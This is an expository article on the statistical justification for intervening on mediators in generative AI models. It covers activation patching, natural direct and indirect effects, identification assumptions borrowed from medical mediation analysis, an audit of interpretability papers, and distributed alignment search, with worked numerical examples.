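# Intervening on mediators in generative AI models: which methods are statistically justified and which are missing

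## What is a mediator in a generative model, and what does it mean to intervene on one?

A generative model takes an input, such as a text prompt, and draws an output from a probability distribution that depends on that input. The output may be text, an image or a protein structure. Between input and output, the model computes many intermediate quantities. A mediator is one of these quantities, or a group of them, through which a change in the input affects the output. Intervening on a mediator means overwriting its value while the model runs, letting the rest of the computation continue from the new value, and recording how the output changes.

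The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a statistical approach that medical researchers use to study how a treatment produces its effect. Interventions on mediators are now a central tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) lists uses ranging from locating factual associations in a model to automatically searching for the components behind a task. But in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), the statistician Edgar Dobriban listed well-justified methods for intervening on mediators among the things the field still lacks.

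### How a transformer turns a prompt into an output

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out the parts that interpretability researchers work on. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one. These vectors form the starting state of the residual stream, which holds one vector per token position. Each layer changes the stream only by adding to it. If x is the state of the stream when a layer begins, the state when it ends is

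x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x)),

leaving aside some rescaling steps.

The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, and the weights sum to one. It then takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, transforms it linearly and adds the result to the stream. For example, if a head at the end of a sentence puts most of its weight on an earlier name, it moves information about that name to the end of the sentence. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries of the intermediate vector, between the two multiplications, are called neurons.

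After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probabilities of the next token, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. The model samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It generates any written reasoning before an answer in the same way.

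A mediator can be a neuron, the output of a head, the output of a whole layer, a direction that combines many neurons, or a written reasoning step. A component's activation is the vector it computes on a given input. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the standard experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a researcher who studies single heads has 144 candidate mediators.

Layers add to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so information can travel around a component as well as through it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that every mediator in a transformer therefore has a bypass. Access also limits who can intervene. Dobriban notes that the companies behind the most powerful models let outsiders send queries but do not show them the internal computation, so independent work on activations relies on models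 with public weights.

### From medicine to language models

Mediation analysis involves a treatment, an outcome, and a mediator on a path between them. In Judea Pearl's 2001 example, a drug treats a disease but also gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug is the treatment, the course of the disease is the outcome, and aspirin is the mediator. A doctor who wants to know how much of the benefit comes from the drug itself has to separate its direct effect from its effect through aspirin.

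In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this scheme to gender bias in language models. Others had already overwritten neurons, for example in image generators and translation systems, but Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit the bias study with popularizing causal scores for neurons and attention heads. In one example from the bias study, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. The treatment replaces "nurse" with "man", which changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4% and the ratio to 13.1. The study measures effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

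Vig and colleagues measured the part of the effect that passes through a mediator by leaving "nurse" in the prompt and setting a chosen neuron or attention head to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". Any change in the ratio must come through that component, because it is the only thing they changed directly.

With a trained model, the experimenter can run the same sentence under any combination of treatment and mediator and read off the result. A clinical trial cannot do this, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, let alone on the drug but taking as much aspirin as they would have without it. Much of the statistical literature on mediation concerns the assumptions that let researchers make such comparisons using data from different people.

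The bias test used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" as the stereotypical continuation and "was screaming" as the other. The treatment changed "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144 together, and the first six that a stepwise search selected were in layers 4 and 5. A copy of the model with random weights showed no such concentration, so the pattern came from training. The other 134 heads can still contribute, since many of them reduced the effect when the experimenters added them to the set, and contributions of opposite sign can cancel.

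The study also gave a reason to intervene. An older method, probing, trains a classifier to predict some property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Overwriting the activation tests whether the model uses that information.

### Indirect object identification and activation patching

Much of the later work uses a simpler task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John". The usual outcome is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference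 of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends this outcome over the probability of the correct answer, partly because probability can miss components that make the answer worse.

An experiment on this task needs two prompts. The clean prompt, a, is the original sentence. The counterfactual prompt, a', is a changed version of equal length, so that the token positions line up. The experimenter then replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other, which is the operation known as activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, counts two prompts and three passes through the model. In the direction now most common, the steps are these:

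1. Run the model on a' and save the activation of the chosen component.
2. Run the model on a and record the logit difference.
3. Run the model on a again, overwrite the component's activation with the saved one, let all later layers recompute, and record the logit difference once more.

This direction is called noising because it puts counterfactual values into a clean run. The reverse, denoising, puts clean values into a run on a'. A full study repeats the procedure over all heads or layers and averages the results over many pairs of prompts.

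Patching only measures the effects of what differs between the two prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show on IOI that what patching finds depends on the choice of a'. If a' has new names in the same grammatical roles, patching finds where the model represents the names. If a' keeps both names in place but exchanges their roles, patching traces the value and position of the indirect object. If a' contains three different names, so that none repeats, patching finds the components that handle the repetition. Patching a component that has the same activation on both prompts changes nothing, however much the model depends on it.

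### The effects in four numbers

Suppose a is the sentence above and a' is "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". Either name is a reasonable completion of a'. Let M be the output of a head that carries forward the information that John has occurred twice, and let Y be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Then Y(a, M(a')) is the value of Y when the model runs on a but M is set to the value it takes on a'. Components that don't depend on M still respond to a, and components that depend on M respond to both a and a'. The values below are invented round numbers.

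| Model runs on | Mediator has its value from | Outcome | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | Y(a, M(a)) | 4 |
| a | a' | Y(a, M(a')) | 3 |
| a' | a | Y(a', M(a)) | 2 |
| a' | a' | Y(a', M(a')) | 0 |

The total effect is the difference between the two ordinary runs:

Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a')) = 4 − 0 = 4.

The odds in favour of "Mary" are e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1, on the clean prompt and even on the counterfactual prompt.

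The natural direct effect is what the change of prompt does while the mediator stays at its counterfactual value:

Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a')) = 3 − 0 = 3.

"Direct" here covers every route that avoids M, including routes through dozens of other heads.

The natural indirect effect, or NIE, is what the clean run loses when only the mediator takes its counterfactual value:

Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) = 4 − 3 = 1.

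Patching this one head lowers the odds from about 55 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the term Y(a, M(a')) appears in both with opposite signs. By this measure, a quarter of that effect passes through M.

The calculation does not use the third row of the table. Denoising would compare that row with the fourth and give 2 − 0 = 2, the pure indirect effect, which differs from the NIE when the mediator interacts with the rest of the model. Pearl's 2001 paper and the gender-bias study both call the pure indirect effect the natural indirect effect, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele in using that name for the noising quantity. Dobriban's formulas agree with theirs once his changed input replaces *a*.

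With real prompts, each term becomes an average over a chosen distribution of sentence pairs, so the effects depend on that distribution. For example, swapping the roles of Mary and John in a', so that "John" becomes the right answer, would change the outcome on a' from 0 to about −4. This would double the total effect even though the model is the same.

### Three reasons to intervene

Researchers overwrite mediators to find out where a computation happens, to explain how it works, or to change what the model does. The operation may be the same in all three cases, but it has to achieve something different in each. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier surveys for often failing to distinguish tools for diagnosis from tools for control.

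Locating a mediator requires only that patching a component changes the output. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a task. Wang and colleagues traced most of the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. The circuit includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

An explanation must also include what those components compute. In the same study's account, the model identifies the names in the sentence, removes the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains, with different groups of heads performing different steps. Patching effects alone could not establish this, so the experimenters also tested the proposed roles. For the "name mover" heads, which supposedly copy a name into the answer, they calculated what each head would write if it put all its attention weight on a single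 name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads copy names, and indirect effects cannot provide this kind of evidence.

An intervention meant to change a model's behaviour is judged by the output and the side effects. An engineer may want a model to stop linking nurses with women without caring how the link arose. Steering, which adds a vector to activations to make a behaviour more or less likely, serves this purpose. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of their survey, treat localization and editing as one goal, for which human understanding is less important. They warn that retraining every parameter of a model could also produce the desired behaviour, but with unintended effects elsewhere, so they ask that an edit be sparse and generalise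 to new inputs.

### The problem as Dobriban states it

Dobriban's September 2025 review of statistical methods for generative AI discusses mediation at the end. He defines the natural direct and indirect effects and notes that when the direct effect is small, the mediator is "a promising target for interventions" to mitigate the effect. He credits this decomposition with identifying components responsible for gender bias and for factual associations. He concludes that "fully rigorous and well-justified methods for interventions on the identified mediators" do not yet exist, and he lists their introduction among the issues for future work.

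The review gives no argument for this judgement. It does not define "well-justified", name a method that falls short or describe a case in which an intervention misled anyone. It cites Zhang and Nanda's recommendations on activation patching as best practices but does not address whether following them would be enough. The judgement is therefore an informed statistician's opinion, and testing it requires examining the methods themselves.

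It is also unclear which interventions the statement concerns. The phrase "identified mediators", soon after the remark about mitigation, suggests the third purpose, in which an engineer wants to alter a component that a study has located. In the invented example, an NIE of 1 measures the effect on one prompt of setting the head to one value. It doesn't measure the effects of other values, or the effects on other prompts or other parts of the output, all of which matter to an engineer who plans to leave the change in place. But the measurement that identified the head was also an intervention. If overwriting an activation needs a justification when the aim is control, it presumably needs one when the aim is to locate or explain.

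An experimenter can compute all four entries in the table, at least for activations in a model with public weights, without the assumptions about unobserved patients that classical mediation analysis requires. The remaining doubts are about what the numbers mean and how far they generalize beyond the runs that produced them.

The review also gives a statistical guarantee about how often a model refuses to answer. The model refuses whenever a risk score exceeds a threshold, which Dobriban derives from the scores on a set of calibration prompts. If a new prompt is exchangeable with those prompts, meaning that every ordering of them all is equally likely, the probability of a refusal is at most a level the user fixes in advance. For steering, by contrast, Dobriban writes that the strength of the added vector "requires careful tuning" and that the method sometimes produces the intended change.

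## What would make an intervention on a mediator statistically justified?

Dobriban's refusal guarantee derives a limit from a defined quantity and a stated assumption. Statisticians who study mediation in people similarly define an effect first, then ask which assumptions would let the available data determine it. If only one value fits both the data and the assumptions, the effect is identified. More data cannot make up for missing assumptions, and Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges in Statistics* that even a large sample may leave a causal question unanswered.

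### What mediation analysis assumes about people

Take a trial in which some patients receive treatment a, others receive a', and doctors record a mediator M and an outcome Y for everyone. Nobody in the trial shows Y(a, M(a')), the outcome under a with the mediator at the level it would have had under a'. Researchers estimate the average of this quantity, written E[Y(a, M(a'))], by combining the two groups:

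E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σₘ E[Y | a, m] × P(m | a').

For each mediator level m, the formula takes the average outcome of patients who received a and had level m, and weights it by how common that level is among patients who received a'. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) proves that a version adjusted for patients' background is correct under certain assumptions about confounding, positivity and consistency.

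Consistency means that the outcome depends on the values of the treatment and the mediator but not on how those values came about. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued that this can fail for body mass index (BMI), because lowering BMI through exercise may affect mortality differently from lowering it through liposuction (discussed in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*). Mortality at a BMI of 20 then has no single value until someone specifies how people reach that BMI. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl accepts that BMI is a coarse proxy for obesity, which a vector of many factors would describe better, but denies that difficulty in measuring this vector makes its effect ill defined.

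Imai and colleagues' assumption about confounding is called sequential ignorability. Let A be the treatment a patient actually receives, X the patient's background characteristics, and ⊥ "is independent of". The assumption is that

{Y(a', m), M(a)} ⊥ A | X, and

Y(a', m) ⊥ M(a) | A = a, X.

The top line holds if the trial assigns the treatment at random. The bottom line assumes that, among patients with the same treatment and background, the mediator is as good as randomised too. In the drug example from Pearl's 2001 paper, researchers can randomise the drug, but patients choose their own dose of aspirin. If sicker patients take more aspirin and recover less often, aspirin will look harmful even if it has no effect. Adjusting for how sick patients were before treatment removes this bias. But X cannot include anything that the treatment changes. For example, if the drug causes insomnia, and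 insomnia affects both aspirin use and recovery, the formula can fail even when researchers measure insomnia.

Positivity requires that patients of every background have some chance of reaching each mediator level used in the calculation under the treatment in question. In their course notes *Statistical Learning in Mediation Analysis*, Benkeser, Díaz and Carone (2021) give the example of immunosuppressed patients, who cannot produce high antibody levels after a vaccine, so researchers cannot observe how well the vaccine would protect them if they did. Researchers can usually check positivity in their data, but not sequential ignorability.

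The last line of sequential ignorability must also hold when a' differs from a. This is the cross-world assumption: the outcome patients would have under one treatment must be independent of the mediator value the same patients would have under the other. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, construct a case in which only this assumption fails. The treatment is knee replacement, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. A hypothetical gene slows walking in people with natural knees. After surgery it cannot affect walking speed, because the knee is artificial, but it causes scarring, which lowers quality of life. The gene therefore links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery, even though it does not confound the two within either treatment group.

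In an invented example, half of the patients carry the gene. Without surgery, carriers walk slowly and everyone else walks normally. With surgery, a quarter of patients walk slowly, regardless of the gene. Quality of life after surgery is 60 for normal walkers. For slow walkers it is 30 with the gene and 50 without it, or 40 on average. Average quality of life after surgery is therefore ¼ × 40 + ¾ × 60 = 55. If patients had surgery but walked as they would have without it, the formula would put the average at ½ × 40 + ½ × 60 = 50. The correct value is ½ × 30 + ½ × 60 = 45, because the patients who would walk slowly without surgery are exactly the gene carriers. The indirect effect through walking speed is therefore 55 − 45 = 10, but the formula gives 55 − 50 = 5.

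*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still calls this the most controversial of the ignorability assumptions. Peng Ding writes in his textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) that no physical experiment can ensure it, and Cinelli and colleagues add that no evidence can refute it. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl traces the difficulty to the need to test the same patients twice. But Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that even a randomised crossover trial, in which every patient receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Such a trial records Y(a, M(a)) and Y(a', M(a')) for each patient, but never Y(a, M(a')). Some statisticians avoid the problem by redefining the effect, for example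 by replacing each patient's own mediator value with a random draw.

### The same assumptions in a neural network

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a chain of equations. With a as the input, they are

H₁ = f₁(a), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

where H₁ and H₂ are activations and Y is a score, such as a logit difference. For a fixed input and a fixed intervention, nothing in the chain is random. Randomness enters only when someone samples the inputs or the interventions. (It also enters when a model samples its own text, so written reasoning needs separate treatment.)

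An intervention on a mediator avoids confounding because the experimenter chooses both the prompt and the mediator's value. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) proves this for a special design in which every path from input to output passes through the mediator. An ordinary transformer has paths around each mediator, but these do not introduce confounding, since no hidden cause can influence a value that the experimenter sets. Confounding returns if a researcher only correlates activations and outputs recorded on ordinary runs, because an earlier head may affect both, just as severe illness may lead to both aspirin use and slow recovery.

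The cross-world assumption also becomes unnecessary. Andrews and Didelez report that checking it in people would require what Robins and Greenland called a "crossover trial without carryover effects", in which everything returns to its original state between treatments. A network with fixed weights does this after every run. Activation patching also goes beyond a crossover trial because it gives Y(a, M(a')) directly, without inferring it from averages over two groups. Like the insomnia in the drug example, almost every component in a transformer responds to the treatment, here the prompt, and affects both later components and the output. Natural effects therefore usually couldn't be identified from recorded data alone.

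Consistency holds as long as the mediator is a vector of numbers. Later layers receive only the numbers, with no information about where they came from, so overwriting a head's output with the vector it already has changes nothing. More generally, consistency is a theorem when structural equations define the counterfactuals, according to a 2015 post on Pearl's blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice.

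Positivity is not guaranteed by construction. Read literally, it fails in every patching experiment that changes anything, because a deterministic network given the exact prompt produces one value of M with probability 1, and the value from the other prompt has probability 0. A useful version has to require that at least one prompt in a wider set would produce the assigned value together with the other activations present. Failure is also harder to notice than in medicine. If a vaccine trial contains no immunosuppressed patients with high antibody levels, the analyst finds an empty cell in the data, whereas a network returns a logit difference for any vector, including one that no text could produce.

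### Five requirements

Rerunning the model gives an exact answer for one pair of prompts and one assigned value. To justify a broader conclusion from that answer, a researcher would have to meet five requirements:

1. The evidence singles out the chosen variable from others that would fit equally well.
2. The assigned value has an exact definition, and the model could reach it in the circumstances studied.
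3. The study names its estimand, the exact quantity that it sets out to measure.
4. The result comes with a measure of its error.
5. A bound limits what the intervention does on inputs that nobody has tried.

Researchers need to single out the variable because mediation analysis in general cannot determine what counts as a mediator. Imai and colleagues note that scientific theory decides this. For example, when parents have a child vaccinated against H1N1 flu, a virologist would study the antibodies as the mediator, while a social scientist might study the form on which the parents acknowledge the risks, since reading it could put them off a second dose. In a network, a head's output, a single direction within that output and a group of several heads all have indirect effects that an experimenter can compute exactly. But the experimenter cannot tell from the effects alone which of these is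 the right unit of explanation or what it represents. Medical researchers usually start with a theory of what the mediator is, whereas researchers working with activations usually have to learn the mediators from high-dimensional data, which Cinelli and colleagues list as an open problem.

Defining the assigned value is easy for a vector but hard for a concept. If a researcher wants to set the gender of the nurse in a sentence to male, many vectors might fit that description, and they may have different effects on the output, just as lowering BMI through exercise or liposuction may have different effects on mortality. Pearl's answer to the obesity problem is to replace BMI with the full vector of factors. The experimenter can do the same here because the vector is available, but the finding then concerns that vector, and extending it to "gender" requires further evidence. Even an exactly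 defined vector may be unreachable, meaning that no prompt produces it.

Naming the estimand matters because similar experiments can estimate different effects. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, which works for that patient only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is measured with aspirin held at the level the patient takes without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect is measured with aspirin held at a chosen dose, and it is not zero if that dose includes some aspirin. Activation patching measures natural effects. An engineer who fixes an attention head at one value for all future prompts produces a controlled effect, which the natural effect may predict poorly.

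Ablating a head can damage the output even if the head has the same activation on both prompts, so the damage is not necessarily an indirect effect. Cinelli and colleagues make the general point that moving a mediator from one fixed value to another can change the outcome even if the treatment never affects the mediator, so the change is not a proper indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that even the natural indirect effect includes interactions with other components, so it also needs careful description.

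A patching result for a single pair of prompts has no sampling error, but researchers are rarely interested in just one pair. They average over many pairs and use the average to describe a task. If the indirect effect has a standard deviation of 2 across pairs, an average over 100 randomly chosen pairs has a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2, which leaves little doubt about the sign of a mean effect of 1. With four pairs, the standard error would be 1, as large as the effect. A justified method would also account for choices such as testing 144 heads and reporting the largest effect.

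A standard error doesn't measure how an intervention would behave on prompts unlike those tested. Cinelli and colleagues cite thalidomide as a failure to generalise. Doctors prescribed it as a sleep aid, but it caused birth defects when pregnant women took it. A drug trial can be free of confounding and still miss such a harm. Similarly, editing a mediator to remove a gender stereotype from test sentences might also alter medical advice or translations. A bound would have to specify the population of prompts and the outcomes that it covers. Dobriban's refusal guarantee does this, but it assumes exchangeability, so it no longer holds when users start sending prompts unlike the calibration set.

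### An audit of interpretability papers

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether researchers state such assumptions. They chose ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features), causal abstraction (which matches a network to a simpler causal model) and probing, and one person coded them. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six partly discussed them. None had a test that could have falsified its causal claim, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis.

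Lin and Liu mainly object to what they call validation metric substitution. Researchers treat a high score on a metric, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without stating the other assumptions the claim needs. Five of the ten papers did this fully and three did it partly. The other two studied how validation can mislead.

In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. None had a dedicated section, and 19 or 26 contained substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Substitution was least common in activation patching papers (two of seven under the stricter rule) and appeared in all six sparse autoencoder papers.

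The larger sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have found a section in the body of a paper. The count of zero therefore shows only that abstracts do not mention such sections, although Lin and Liu call it robust. The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for the disclosure of assumptions and 0.43 for substitution. The ten papers support the narrower conclusion that well-known studies have omitted an explicit list of assumptions. Lin and Liu chose them deliberately and say that they cannot show how common the omission is.

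They propose that authors state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, test or stress at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, they list the assumptions that the chosen components account for all causal pathways, that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the outcome measure reflects the property of interest.

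An indirect effect doesn't depend on the first two of these assumptions, because the experimenter computes it exactly, whatever other pathways exist or become active. The assumptions become necessary when a researcher goes from claiming that "patching this head lowers the logit difference by 1" to claiming that "this circuit is how the model does the task". Lin and Liu's slogan, "Validation is not identification", applies to that step. Their norm is also weaker than the five requirements, since a researcher could disclose that an assigned value is unreachable and still comply. The norm also doesn't require a measure of sampling error or a bound for new inputs.

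### Does a method that works need a proof?

Lin and Liu mention the objection that mechanistic interpretability is engineering rather than causal science. They answer that their norm applies only to papers that use causal language, so an engineer can avoid it by making descriptive claims. But this leaves open whether the engineer needs any justification.

Medicine offers some support for the objection. Cinelli and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration came to require randomised experiments for drug approval, and they quote the remark that experiments "reveal but do not explain causal relationships". A drug can pass a trial before anyone knows its mechanism. Similarly, if an engineer adds a vector to a model and finds fewer stereotyped completions on fresh prompts, that is evidence that the edit works, whatever the vector represents. An engineer who only wants to control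 the model therefore doesn't need proof that the variable is the right one. An unreachable activation may also be acceptable if the edited model performs well, but the model's ordinary behaviour is then a weaker guide to whether it will continue to do so.

Despite this objection, the engineer still has to name the quantity, measure the error and limit the harm on new inputs, because "it works" is a claim about an outcome, a population of prompts and a rate of failure. Thalidomide worked as a sleep aid, but it also caused severe birth defects. Dobriban's refusal guarantee is a useful precedent because it treats the model as a black box. Its proof concerns how often the model refuses and doesn't require an explanation of why.

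## How does one know that the chosen variable is the right one?

A researcher who wants to explain a model, not just control it, has to show that the chosen variable is the right one. Suppose a study concludes that GPT-2 small completes a prompt ending in "John gave a drink to" by storing which of the prompt's two names came first. Overwriting an activation and seeing the answer change supports that conclusion only if the activation holds this information, the model normally uses it, and no other variable would explain the result equally well.

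### Kinds of mediator

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, and a researcher can overwrite each one in turn and compare the effects. But the model does not necessarily store one concept per unit. Mueller and colleagues compare these built-in units with others that researchers have to construct.

| Mediator | How researchers find it | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
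| Whole layer | Test each one | There are few to test | It holds many kinds of information |
| Attention head | Test each one | It often captures a relation between tokens | It usually has several roles |
| Neuron | Test each one | It is the smallest built-in unit | It often responds to unrelated inputs |
| Direction or subspace | Train on labelled examples or a proposed algorithm | It can capture a variable spread over many neurons | Someone has to propose the variable first |
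| Sparse autoencoder feature | Train a network to reconstruct activations | It needs no prior hypothesis | It needs a label, and may not affect the output |

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, such as capitalised words, animal names and single digits, so an experimenter cannot use it to change just one of them. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a vector with n entries can represent many more than n concepts as directions if only a few are active at once. A direction is a weighted sum of neuron activations, such as 0.8 times one plus 0.6 times another, and a subspace combines several directions. The weights can take any values, so researchers cannot test every direction. Instead, they train an additional component to find useful ones, so the result also depends on the training data and on chance.

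A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions at once. Its encoder φ turns an activation vector h into a longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and its decoder ψ rebuilds h from that list. Training minimises

‖h − ψ(φ(h))‖² + λ‖φ(h)‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, with weight λ, favours lists with few active features. Neither term involves the language model's output, so a feature can help reconstruct activations without influencing what the model writes.

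The best variable depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues suggest that layers, heads or neurons may be enough to locate a behaviour. They recommend subspaces for testing a specific hypothesis about how the model works, and fine-grained directions, such as autoencoder features, as a starting point when there is no hypothesis.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network computes a particular variable. The researcher writes down a small algorithm with named intermediate variables, and a rule τ that translates the network's activations into values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if translating the result of an intervention always gives the same answer as carrying out the translated intervention on the algorithm. In symbols, for every input x and every intervention that sets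 activations I to values i,

τ(network(x) with I set to i) = algorithm(τ(x)) with τ(I) set to τ(i).

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace the activations thought to hold the variable with their values from another input, the source. They make the same swap in the algorithm, where the correct result is known, and check whether the two answers agree. The interchange accuracy is the share of swaps on which they do.

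An ordinary patching experiment tests whether the output changes. An interchange intervention is a stricter test, because the output must change to the answer the algorithm predicts and stay the same when the algorithm predicts no change.

### Distributed alignment search

Early interchange interventions swapped whole neurons or groups of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find variables that are spread across neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, in which some coordinates hold the variables and the rest hold activity that is irrelevant to them. The method has five steps:

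1. Choose an algorithm, a place in the network and the number of coordinates, k, that the variable may occupy.
2. Apply an invertible map R to the activation vectors of the base and the source, giving z = Rh for each. In the standard version R is a rotation, so it changes the axes without losing information.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's z with those of the source, and keep the others.
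4. Apply R⁻¹ to return to the network's own coordinates, and let the later layers run.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the network's answer match the algorithm's, and repeat with new pairs of inputs.

If b is the base, s the source and y* the algorithm's answer after the swap, the training loss is

L(R) = −Σ log p(y* | b, with k coordinates from s),

where p is the probability that the network gives to y* and the sum runs over the training pairs. The network's weights stay fixed. Only R changes. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), called Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to swap.

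Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then checks whether both are 1.

If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), swapping the variable for the first input changes it from 0 to 1 in the algorithm, so the answer should become "true". In the network, the base gives hidden values (−0.34, 0.94) and the source gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing only the base's h₁ with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the network still answers "false". The neuron h₁ is therefore not the variable for the first input, because it mixes both inputs.

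Now rotate the axes by 20 degrees:

z₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and z₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂.

This undoes the mixing, so the base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Swapping z₁ gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm requires.

This is the only one of the 16 possible combinations of base and source on which swapping h₁ fails, so the wrong variable has an interchange accuracy of 94%, compared with 100% for the right one. Always answering "false" would score 75%.

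On a harder task, a network saw two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm first decides whether each pair matches. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found subspaces for both decisions with 100% interchange accuracy, whereas no alignment with groups of neurons exceeded 73%. An alternative algorithm that stored the identity of the first object scored about 50%, the chance level. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the training data, so they show how well a rotation can fit rather than how well it generalises.

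Another experiment shows that a variable can be mislabeled even when the score is perfect. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that matched the variable "the first word implies the second" with 100% accuracy. But a further rotation divided this subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so the model had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. In the equality network, where the result had looked equally good before this check, the check found no representation of the individual objects inside the variable for equality.

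### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

A swap can also succeed by making the model do something that it normally doesn't do. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first also contains the number, but it is disconnected because no later computation uses it. The second would affect the output if its value changed, but it is dormant because its value is always 0.

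Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, and the experimenter swaps the component along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The swap changes the base's hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had swapped the third unit, even though the third unit still holds 1. The component differs between the two inputs because of the disconnected first unit, and swapping it changes the output because it activates the dormant second unit.

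Transformer MLPs have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, a matrix compresses the 3,072 neurons of each MLP into the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on the output, but they can still differ between prompts.

Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They used DAS to look for a single direction that encodes which name came first, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had earlier studied the circuit and found no significant contribution from this MLP. The swaps were meant to make the model prefer the wrong name. A 100% reduction in the logit difference means that the two names have equal logits on average.

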